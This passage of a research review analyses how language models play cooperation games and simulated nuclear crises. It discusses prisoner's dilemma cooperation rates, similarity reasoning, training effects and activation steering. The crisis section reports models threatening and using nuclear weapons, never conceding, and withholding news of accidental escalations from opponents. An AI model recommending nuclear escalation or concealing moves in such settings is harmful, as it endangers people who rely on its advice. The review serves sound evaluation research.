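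This severity adds little deterrence. In a game with a 90% chance of continuing, forgiving a quarter of defections already deters a selfish opponent who understands the policy. Cutting forgiveness from 10% to almost none therefore deters no additional defections by such an opponent, but makes accidents do much more harm. The danger is greater in a military crisis, where one side can misread a move as an attack, and some crisis simulations include such accidents.

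Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, measured how errors affected strategies that models wrote in advance. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt, then turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with or without a 10% chance that each move would flip. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players, four of each attitude, in which successful attitudes spread until one took over.

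Errors helped the aggressive strategies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the simplest prompt, the share of simulations in which aggression took over rose from 2% to 24% for Claude's strategies and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. In 9 of the 12 combinations, aggression still took over in less than the one-third of simulations expected by chance, so the errors mostly reduced the advantage of the less aggressive strategies without reversing it.

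## Cooperation beyond what equilibrium predicts, and its causes

Current language models almost always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma when prompted to maximise their points. In repeated games with a known end, two of these models cooperated 40% and 57% of the time, although defection is usually the equilibrium strategy there too.

### What counts as excess cooperation

Cooperation is excessive here when no equilibrium allows it. All cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is excessive, because defecting always gives a player a higher payoff. The same is true of all cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Even empty threats can't sustain cooperation in that game, because the worst a player can do to an opponent is defect. A selfish player will defect in the last round anyway, so threatening to do so gives the opponent no reason to cooperate.

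Steady cooperation doesn't necessarily exceed what equilibrium predicts if the players don't know which round is last. In a single round of chicken, two drivers who are both certain to swerve cooperate more than equilibrium predicts, but the same behavior may fit an equilibrium in the early rounds of a longer game.

This definition assumes that players care only about their own points and know this about each other. A player who also values the other's points is playing a different game, in which cooperating may be the equilibrium. Excess cooperation can therefore result from a player's preferences as well as from mistakes.

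### From 1.5% to 71.5%

Across Affonso's ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, with the other 23 models in between. In eight of the ten games, defecting is always better in a single round, and the models knew how many rounds they would play, so equilibrium predicts no cooperation in those eight. People cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

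Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. Comparing models of similar size gives a more mixed picture:

| Line of models | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-4.1: 38.5% | GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1% | – | GPT-5: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
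| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% | – | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% |

A company's past trend is a poor guide to how much its next model will cooperate. OpenAI's and Google's cheaper models did move in opposite directions, but between each company's two latest larger models, cooperation more than doubled for OpenAI and fell by over a third for Google. The margins of error for these four models are 6 to 10 points, so chance probably doesn't explain either change.

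Models' cooperation rates differ partly because they faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, far less than Opus 4.6. But Haiku played other language models as well as programs, and its opponents defected in half of their moves. Opus played only programs, which defected in 28% of theirs. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to cooperation as it actually did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. Opus's rate after the first round was 68%, so this adjustment removes almost half the gap. The adjustment may be too large, because some of Haiku's opponents were probably retaliating for Haiku's own defections.

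### The same models in a single round

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, while the other eight defected essentially every time.

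Both studies included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave the options neutral names, so these two models don't cooperate in every game with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason for the difference is repetition, since cooperating until near the end scores well against opponents such as tit-for-tat. But repetition can't explain why the larger Claude models often cooperated even in the last round.

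The instructions also differed. Kundu and colleagues told the models to maximise their points, while Affonso mentions no such goal in describing the prompts. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to run one-round and repeated games with the same instructions.

### Whether the word "Cooperate" is enough

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found three models that cooperated in every round when the options were named Cooperate and Defect. They then changed the prompt in steps, removing the game's name, rescaling the payoffs without changing the incentives, and finally renaming the options Circle and Square. The table shows the first player's cooperation rate when two copies of a model played 50 rounds and answered without reasoning first.

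| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models' cooperation fell sharply only when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

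This is strong evidence that the words affected the choice. But the cooperation may not have exceeded what equilibrium predicts, because the prompts mentioned no last round, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know when the game will end. The word "Cooperate" may have led each copy to expect that equilibrium. A one-round version would test this, because it has no cooperative equilibrium.

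The effect also weakened when the models reasoned step by step. Llama-3-70B then defected in almost every round, and the two Qwen models cooperated in at most about 22% and 15% of rounds on average. All four models are old, and many current models reason before they answer. The models Affonso tested cooperated at high rates with randomly chosen letters as labels for the options, so the names of the options can't explain those results.

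Other changes in wording can still affect how models play. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cooperated most when the game was presented as a story about sharing between friends. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing the language of the prompt sometimes shifts strategic behaviour as much as changing the model.

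### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the effect of the words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and the final numbers determine the probability of each possible next word. A method called the logit lens converts the numbers from an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last.

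The first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers favoured Defect. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise, to 97%, but the probability fell only to 82% in its last layers. When the actions were labelled Circle and Square instead, the late rise in Llama-3-8B disappeared.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a "cooperative override" triggered by the words suppresses equilibrium play. However, the readings don't track behaviour closely. When the game lost its name, Llama-3-8B went from 2% to 100% cooperation at temperature 0, while its layer readings barely changed. The prompts behind the readings also asked for step-by-step reasoning, under which Llama-3-70B nearly always defected, despite its final reading of 82% for Cooperate. (The paper counts this as a match only because it misreads a Nash distance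 of 0 as full cooperation.)

A steering test provides better evidence about cause. The researchers found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that they expected to correspond to cooperation. They set the activations' component along that direction to a chosen value, at one layer and one position in the text, and changed nothing else. As they increased the value in 20 steps, the probability of Cooperate rose from 0% to 92.5% without ever falling, and the model's text stayed fluent.

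This shows that changing the direction can change the choice, but not that the model normally decides this way. When the researchers repeated the search with new prompts, they consistently found a different direction, and fixing its value never raised the probability of Cooperate above 51%. They ran the steering test only on Llama-3-8B, which defected in the named game, not on the models that always cooperated.

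### Cooperating because the other player thinks alike

A selfish player might cooperate because it expects a similar opponent to make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalize this as a *b*-similarity equilibrium. All players start with the same strategy, and a player considering a switch expects the opponent to make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise to stay put. The strategy is an equilibrium if no switch looks profitable to that player. When *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, and when *b* is 1, players choose whatever would be best if everyone did it.

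In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and expects to gain 2b, where b is the probability that the opponent makes the same switch, so cooperation is worthwhile if b is above 1/2.

The researchers told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by 60% to 80%. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash switched sharply to cooperation at 50%, as the theory predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5, the predicted threshold fell to 20%, and the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at much lower scores.

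In their written reasoning, the models nearly always cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players, so this cooperation appears to be mostly self-interested. But the premise that the players are similar can also support defection. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, where it argued that both players would recognise defection as the better option and therefore both defect. GPT-5.4 mini treated the other player's choice as independent of its own and defected at every similarity level.

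In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They may therefore cooperate with copies because they expect them to choose alike, rather than out of loyalty.

Models can also accept evidence of similarity too readily. In some prompts, Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to these scores much as they did to others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told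 only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The idea also predicted behaviour less well with three players. In a public goods game where each contribution took half a point from the player and gave half a point to each of the other two, the threshold for cooperation was again 1/2, but only Gemini contributed at high rates above that threshold. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing.

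### Similar drivers in chicken

Similar drivers should swerve more often, because a driver who becomes more likely to go straight expects the opponent to do the same. With the payoffs from the start of the report, a driver's average payoff is its chance of going straight, minus the opponent's chance of going straight, minus 10 times the chance of a crash.

Suppose both drivers go straight with probability p, and one considers raising its own probability by a tiny amount ε. It gains ε directly but expects the opponent's probability to rise by bε, for a net gain of (1 − b)ε. The chance of a crash rises by about (1 + b)pε, which costs 10 times that amount. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

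p = (1 − b) / (10(1 + b)).

| Similarity b | Chance that each driver goes straight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 0% | none |

Always swerving is an equilibrium only when b is exactly 1. At any lower value, a driver can gain by going straight very rarely.

Kundu and colleagues asked five models for their probabilities in this game. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, most gave the mixed equilibrium, which is to go straight 10% of the time. Several current models can therefore state the right mixture for a standard game of chicken, but other experiments provide little evidence that models actually play one.

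Adding a similarity score usually made the models certain to swerve, even at low scores. The formula predicts a change in this direction, but a smaller one. The models may have compared only always swerving with always going straight. A driver who switches to always going straight expects 1 point if the opponent keeps swerving and −10 if the opponent switches too, which averages 1 − 11b at similarity b. On that comparison, swerving is better at any similarity above 1/11, or about 9%.

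At 0% similarity, the predicted rate of going straight was 10%, but Gemma always went straight and Gemini did so 30% of the time. In their reasoning, they took "0% similar" to mean that the opponent would do the opposite, in which case going straight always wins, whereas in the formula 0% means that the two choices are independent. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed neither pattern, going straight between 10% and 30% of the time at most scores below 80%.

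### Whether training makes models cooperative

After learning to predict text, models go through further training that teaches them to be helpful and, at some companies, fair. Affonso suggests that this training gives Anthropic's models a lasting preference for cooperation. These models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning two to three times as often as other companies' models did. But companies also differ in their data, model sizes and training methods, so this comparison can't show which difference is the cause. Models from the same company can also behave very differently, as OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

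*M-CARE* (2026) points out that comparing the same model before and after this training would isolate its effect. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for seven families of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It tested each family after initial training, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

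Later training reduced cooperation. When players could see the last 40 rounds of a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the original models cooperated about 54% of the time. This fell to 13% to 16% after training on examples, and to 9% to 12% after the last stage of training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar pattern inside Llama-3-8B, where the late rise toward Cooperate was even stronger before instruction training and the last layer didn't reverse it.

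These results count against the idea that such training generally creates cooperation, but the original models may not have been generous. Their cooperation rate stayed near 54% whether cooperating gave others 2.4 times what the cooperator gave up or only 1.1 times, and a model choosing at random would produce much the same pattern. Training may have taught the models to take the game into account. The models are also small, and the methods used on Claude could have a different effect.

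The trained models still responded only weakly to costs. Liu and colleagues included the volunteer's dilemma, which resembles chicken with more players. Everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but each volunteer bears a cost. With three players, the one-round mixed equilibrium has each volunteering 65% of the time when the cost is an eighth of the benefit, and 6% when it is seven-eighths. Among models that had finished training, the rate fell only from 46% to 34%. Repeated play allows other equilibria, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but the models clearly weren't playing the one-round mixed equilibrium.

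Liu and colleagues also found that models cooperate even when there are no future rounds to justify it. They showed models a record of earlier play in a public goods game and asked for one more decision. The models contributed 74% of the time when told the round was the last, and 73% when told another round was 99% likely. Withholding always gives a higher payoff in a last round, so every last-round contribution exceeded what equilibrium predicts.

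### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the payoffs alone can't distinguish similarity from concern for the other player as a cause of cooperation. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who values the other's points at a fraction w of its own will give up 1 point to give the other 2 if w is above 1/2. The threshold for similarity is also 1/2, and both fall to 1/5 when the benefit rises to 5. Payoffs alone can't distinguish the two in chicken either, because replacing b with w in the formula gives the equilibrium for two drivers who care about each other's points.

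An experimenter would instead have to change the labels, the link between the players' choices, or the model's training. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the three explanations predict the following:

| Change | If wording causes cooperation | If similarity does | If learned fairness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Cooperate and Defect with neutral letters | It falls | No change | No change |
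| Let a coin choose the other player's move, but give that player the points | No change | It disappears | It continues |
| Test the model before its training in helpfulness and fairness | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | It is much lower |

In the coin version, the other player can still benefit, but its move can't depend on how either player reasons. A model that kept cooperating under neutral labels would show concern for the other player, or at least a habit of acting as if it cared.

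Of the existing results, Claude's cooperation in the last round of Affonso's games is the most likely to reflect learned fairness. The labels were neutral, the opponents were programs, and nobody could retaliate afterwards. Claude is unlikely to have cooperated because it believed its opponent was similar to itself, since Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in Kundu and colleagues' game when the prompt didn't mention similarity. But Haiku is smaller than the models that cooperated most in the last round of Affonso's games, and it was instructed to maximise its points.

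Those instructions matter because helpfulness and fairness can conflict. A helpful model should defect if its user asks for as many points as possible, even if it would otherwise prefer a fair result. Kundu and colleagues' experiment therefore can't rule out that the models prefer fairness but set it aside to pursue the user's goal. Repeating the experiment without the instruction would show what the models do by default. Za and colleagues found that identical instructions to be rational moved different models in opposite directions, so researchers can't assume that such an instruction would affect every model the same way.

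## How models escalate in simulated crises

Language models acting as leaders of nuclear powers often threaten each other and sometimes use nuclear weapons. In one tournament of 21 crises, they never made a concession. It is hard to tell how far this behavior departs from equilibrium, because simulations rarely specify how bad a nuclear war would be for the players.

### When to give up

The usual benchmark for a drawn-out contest is the war of attrition, in which the side that holds out longer wins a prize. Let the prize be worth v and holding out cost each side c per unit of time, and suppose each side gives up at a constant rate h. Holding out for a short time Δ costs cΔ and wins the prize with probability hΔ, which is worth vhΔ. The cost and the gain are equal when

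h = c/v.

At this rate neither side can do better by quitting sooner or later, so both giving up at rate c/v is an equilibrium.

If the prize is worth 20 and each side loses 1 per unit of time, each side quits at a rate of 1/20, or about 5% per unit of time. The contest ends when either side quits, so it lasts 10 units on average. Each side therefore loses an average of 10 during the contest and gains an average of 10 from winning the prize half the time. Its average payoff is 0, the same as for quitting at once. About 14% of contests last longer than 20 units, and by then even the winner's losses exceed the value of the prize.

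A side that has already spent 30 competing for a prize worth 20 cannot get the money back, so it faces the same choice as at the start and still gives up at a rate of 5%. A long and ruinous contest therefore doesn't prove that either side played badly. In other equilibria, one side quits immediately because it expects the other to hold out. But two sides that would never give up are not in equilibrium, since either would gain by quitting.

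As in chicken, each side gives up at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving up and holding out. If only the first side's cost doubles, the second side should give up twice as often, and the first no more often than before.

The main drawback of holding out in a nuclear crisis is the risk of disaster. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) analyses a war of attrition in which disaster strikes at a random time unless one side concedes first. If disaster strikes, both sides get 0. Otherwise, the side that concedes gets 1 and the side that prevails gets 1 plus a benefit b. Each side has only a private estimate of its own benefit. A simpler version, in which both sides know that b is the same for each, shows how the risk matters.

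Let disaster occur at rate λ. Waiting a little longer gains b if the opponent concedes and loses 1 if disaster strikes, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side concedes at rate λ/b. The chance that the crisis ends in disaster is then

λ/(λ + 2λ/b) = b/(b + 2).

When b is 1, one crisis in three ends in disaster, and when b is 2, half do. The rate λ cancels out. If each moment is half as dangerous, both sides hold out twice as long, and disaster is just as likely. Sorokin and Winter prove a similar result for their fuller model. They also show that higher stakes make a peaceful ending less likely and that, if the two sides start out alike, more accurate knowledge of one's own stakes makes it more likely.

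### Early crisis simulations

The first widely cited experiments compared models with each other or with people rather than with an equilibrium. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models act for invented nations and scored how far they escalated over time. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

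*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses were sometimes more aggressive than the experts' and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants over two rounds of geopolitical scenarios. The models and the people both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the people were in the middle of the models' range. Rising severity is therefore not unique to language models, although the scenarios may have called for stronger responses as they unfolded.

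### Two nuclear powers and thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. All three models now have successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Alpha therefore had more to gain from nuclear escalation, and Beta from conventional war.

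Each turn had three phases, which both models completed without seeing the other's current choice:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.

The model chose its action from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only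 the names and descriptions.

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced knew that the change was unintended. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one.

### How the rules decide a winner

After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two hidden scores. A side won outright if it led by 5 points. Otherwise, the side ahead at the time limit won. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. If both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but Payne's rules do not define how much worse that was than losing.

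Payne assumes that the players want security for their state, perhaps with territory or power as a proxy, but acknowledges that the code does not make this explicit. Without payoffs, the game has no defined equilibrium.

The rules don't give a payoff for mutual destruction. This omission matters most near the end of the game, when that payoff can determine whether a nuclear attack is sensible. Suppose a player is about to lose on the last turn, and an all-out nuclear attack would win the game unless the opponent launched one too. If winning is worth 20, losing 0 and mutual destruction −100, attacking is worthwhile when the chance that the opponent also attacks is below 20/120, or one in six. If mutual destruction is no worse than losing, attacking can't make the player worse off.

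The war of attrition is also an imperfect benchmark for this game. A side that concedes in a war of attrition stops incurring losses, but a small concession in Payne's game gave up territory on that turn without ending the crisis or stopping further losses. Only complete surrender ended the game at once.

### No concessions

Across about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight concessions. If the models had had even a 1% chance of conceding each time, a run that long without a concession would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Claude opened one game this way, in a scenario that included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, and won.

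Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than capitulation in training, or may see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the prompts encouraged that view of concession. All three scenarios without a deadline included a warning that backing down would set off a cascade of defections or challenges. According to the prompt for another scenario, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A player who believed these warnings and wanted to hold territory had little reason to concede.

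Models might still refuse to concede if the experimenter removed the warnings and penalized war. The experimenter could test this by giving nuclear war a stated payoff and letting a concession end the crisis. These changes would also make the game similar enough to a war of attrition to compare the rate at which models concede with the equilibrium rate.

### What happened after nuclear threats

Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use (a limited strike on a military target). Payne's appendix instead gives 4 de-escalations after 28 such actions, or 14%. One more de-escalation would raise that to 18%.

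These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. Nuclear threats may have helped if that rate was 10%, but backfired if it was 40%. Some opponents may also have been pushed to a higher level by an accident and come back down on the next turn regardless of what the other model did.

Payne recorded 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 77 of them, or 27%. De-escalation is a demanding test of deterrence, since a threat can deter an opponent from escalating without making it back down. The other 208 cases include opponents that stayed at the same level, and some of those might have escalated without the threat. The figures are therefore better evidence about compellence, since they show that threats seldom made an opponent pull back.

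Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure may be too high because it includes every action with a hidden score of 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a state threatened strategic nuclear attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

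The results also depended heavily on which models were playing. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated within 16 turns to threatening to destroy cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Each of these pairings played only one game, so chance could explain some of this difference.

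### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model. The average actions are on Payne's hidden scale, where 80 is a full-scale conventional assault and 250 is a nuclear test meant as a demonstration.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
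|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games (75%) with one. If its six wins had been distributed at random over the twelve games, the chance of all six falling in the deadline games would have been only about 3%. GPT-5.2 faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often in the deadline games, which may explain part of the rise. It doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

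The scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline itself may not be the cause. In one deadline scenario, the prompt said that only "decisive nuclear action" could prevent certain destruction. In another, it said that "all options must be considered" because the alternative was national annihilation. None of the scenarios without a deadline referred so directly to using nuclear weapons.

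Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks time pressure explains the change. The evidence includes earlier rounds with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told in the prompt that survival required striking first. This comparison is fairer, but Payne gives no figures for it. Claude's and Gemini's average actions barely changed between the two groups of games, so the deadline scenarios did not make every model more aggressive.

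GPT-5.2 also mentioned the deadline in its written reasoning. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind and had no turns left to recover. It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This fits the last step of backward induction, since the opponent could not retaliate within the game.

However, the models also knew about the 40-turn limit in the other games. Backward induction applies to 40 rounds as much as to 15, so a longer game should not by itself have made GPT-5.2 passive. When two copies of GPT-5.2 reached turn 40, the losing side still held back. In the only other game that lasted that long, Claude faced GPT-5.2 from what it called a catastrophic position, jumped to a strategic nuclear threat on turn 40, and won. GPT-5.2 may therefore have needed a prompt that stressed the deadline to escalate, although it's unclear whether the models knew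 that territory would decide the game at turn 40.

Three full-scale nuclear attacks occurred in the tournament, all in deadline games. Gemini chose one, on turn 4 of the scenario about an imminent first strike. The other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

Both accidents happened on the final turn of games that Gemini lost, so they may have inflated GPT-5.2's success. Without those two wins, GPT-5.2's record in games with a deadline would be four out of eight. It might still have won both games without the accidents, because the actions it chose were already extreme.

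Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 holds back because human raters rewarded cautious answers during its training, and that enough pressure can overcome this caution. GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as strictly limited to military targets, which fits the idea that some restraint remained. But the experiment didn't test a version of GPT-5.2 without that training, so it can't show where the restraint came from.

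### Asking for a single decision

Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on single questions instead of a continuing game. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios. The models advised a nuclear-armed state by choosing among five options: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

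Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

Payne's 95% is a share of games, and each game offers many chances to use a weapon, so it can't be compared directly with these much lower rates. The 28 actions in Payne's appendix are about 5% of the choices made before the final turn. Counting every final-turn choice as another such action would raise the share to at most 11%. Payne's 268 nuclear-level actions are about 44% of choices, roughly twice the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for threats and use together. Payne's category is broader, since it includes weapons tests and moving weapons forward, but his simulation probably did produce more nuclear threats.

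Alarming wording explains only part of such a difference. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described the state's survival as at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for DeepSeek, but did not change significantly for Claude or Gemini. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating and a scoring rule that rewarded going further, neither of which a single question can reproduce.

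The country the model was advising made more difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models chose nuclear options in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The models may have been following what they had learned about each country's policies. Payne's leader profiles could have had a similar effect, since Beta's leader was described as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. But each model played both states, and Payne reports that the differences between models persisted in either role.

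Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got five identical answers for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single game can therefore be a poor guide to what a model usually does, especially when one unusual move changes the rest of the game.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game. A player who wanted only to win should have launched as soon as the rules allowed, because retaliation was impossible. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rules were the same in both languages, so these models can't have been choosing solely to win.

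### Inferring payoffs from choices

If a game's rules don't specify payoffs, researchers can try to infer them from what the players do. Adl and Williams (2026) tried this in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, in a game about American pressure to acquire Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, all six players chose simultaneously from eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure, appealing to an institution or conceding.

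Adl and Williams assumed that a player's payoff depends on its own gain, on rewarding kindness or punishing hostility, on avoiding unequal outcomes, on respecting norms, and on keeping commitments. They scored each action on these five factors and looked for the weights that best explained how often a model chose it. Their formula makes actions with higher payoffs more likely, but does not assume that the player always chooses the best one.

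Suppose a threat gains a player 0.5 more than an offer but breaks a norm, and a model makes one threat for every four offers. Under the formula, the weighted payoff from a threat must be lower than that from an offer by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If the model gives its own gain a weight of 2, the extra gain is worth 1, so its weight on respecting norms must be 2.4. If it gives its own gain a weight of 1, its weight on norms must be 1.9. Comparing more actions narrows down which combination of weights fits best.

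This method assumes that choices follow payoffs, so a good fit is not evidence that models play an equilibrium. Adl and Williams also estimated each player's weights separately, treating the others' past moves as given. To test for equilibrium play, they would need to compute the equilibrium implied by the inferred payoffs and check whether it predicts choices in new games.

Adl and Williams derived from their theory a condition under which concern for fairness and reciprocity should outweigh the temptation to coerce. All eight models met it, but Kimi K2.6, which met it by the widest margin, escalated the most. The estimated weights are also rough. When Adl and Williams tested their method on artificial data with known weights, the average errors were more than half as large as the range of the true weights, so they rely on the signs and rankings of the estimates, not on their sizes.

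The data have a more basic problem. Adl and Williams classified 1,160 of their 3,615 games as output from a mock program that stood in for the models. They could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games came from real models, so they based their main conclusions on the English games. But their English sample is the same size as the full set of 2,572 English games, so it seems to include 317 mock ones.

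This affects one of the paper's more surprising findings, that the United States sometimes gained concessions without coercion. It happened in 58 of the 3,080 games without technical failures, but 49 of those 58 were in Danish or Chinese. It happened in only 9 of the 2,037 English games.

### Coercive and legal prompts

Adl and Williams started with a simple two-player game in which the United States offers partnership or applies pressure, and Denmark accepts or resists. The American payoff comes first:

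| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States offers partnership | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| United States applies pressure | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does. Denmark has the payoff order of chicken, so it does best by yielding to pressure and resisting an offer. The only equilibrium is therefore for the United States to apply pressure and Denmark to yield.

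In the English games with a neutral prompt, however, 87% of actions were cooperative. This doesn't show that the models departed from equilibrium, because the full simulation had six players, more actions and repeated rounds.

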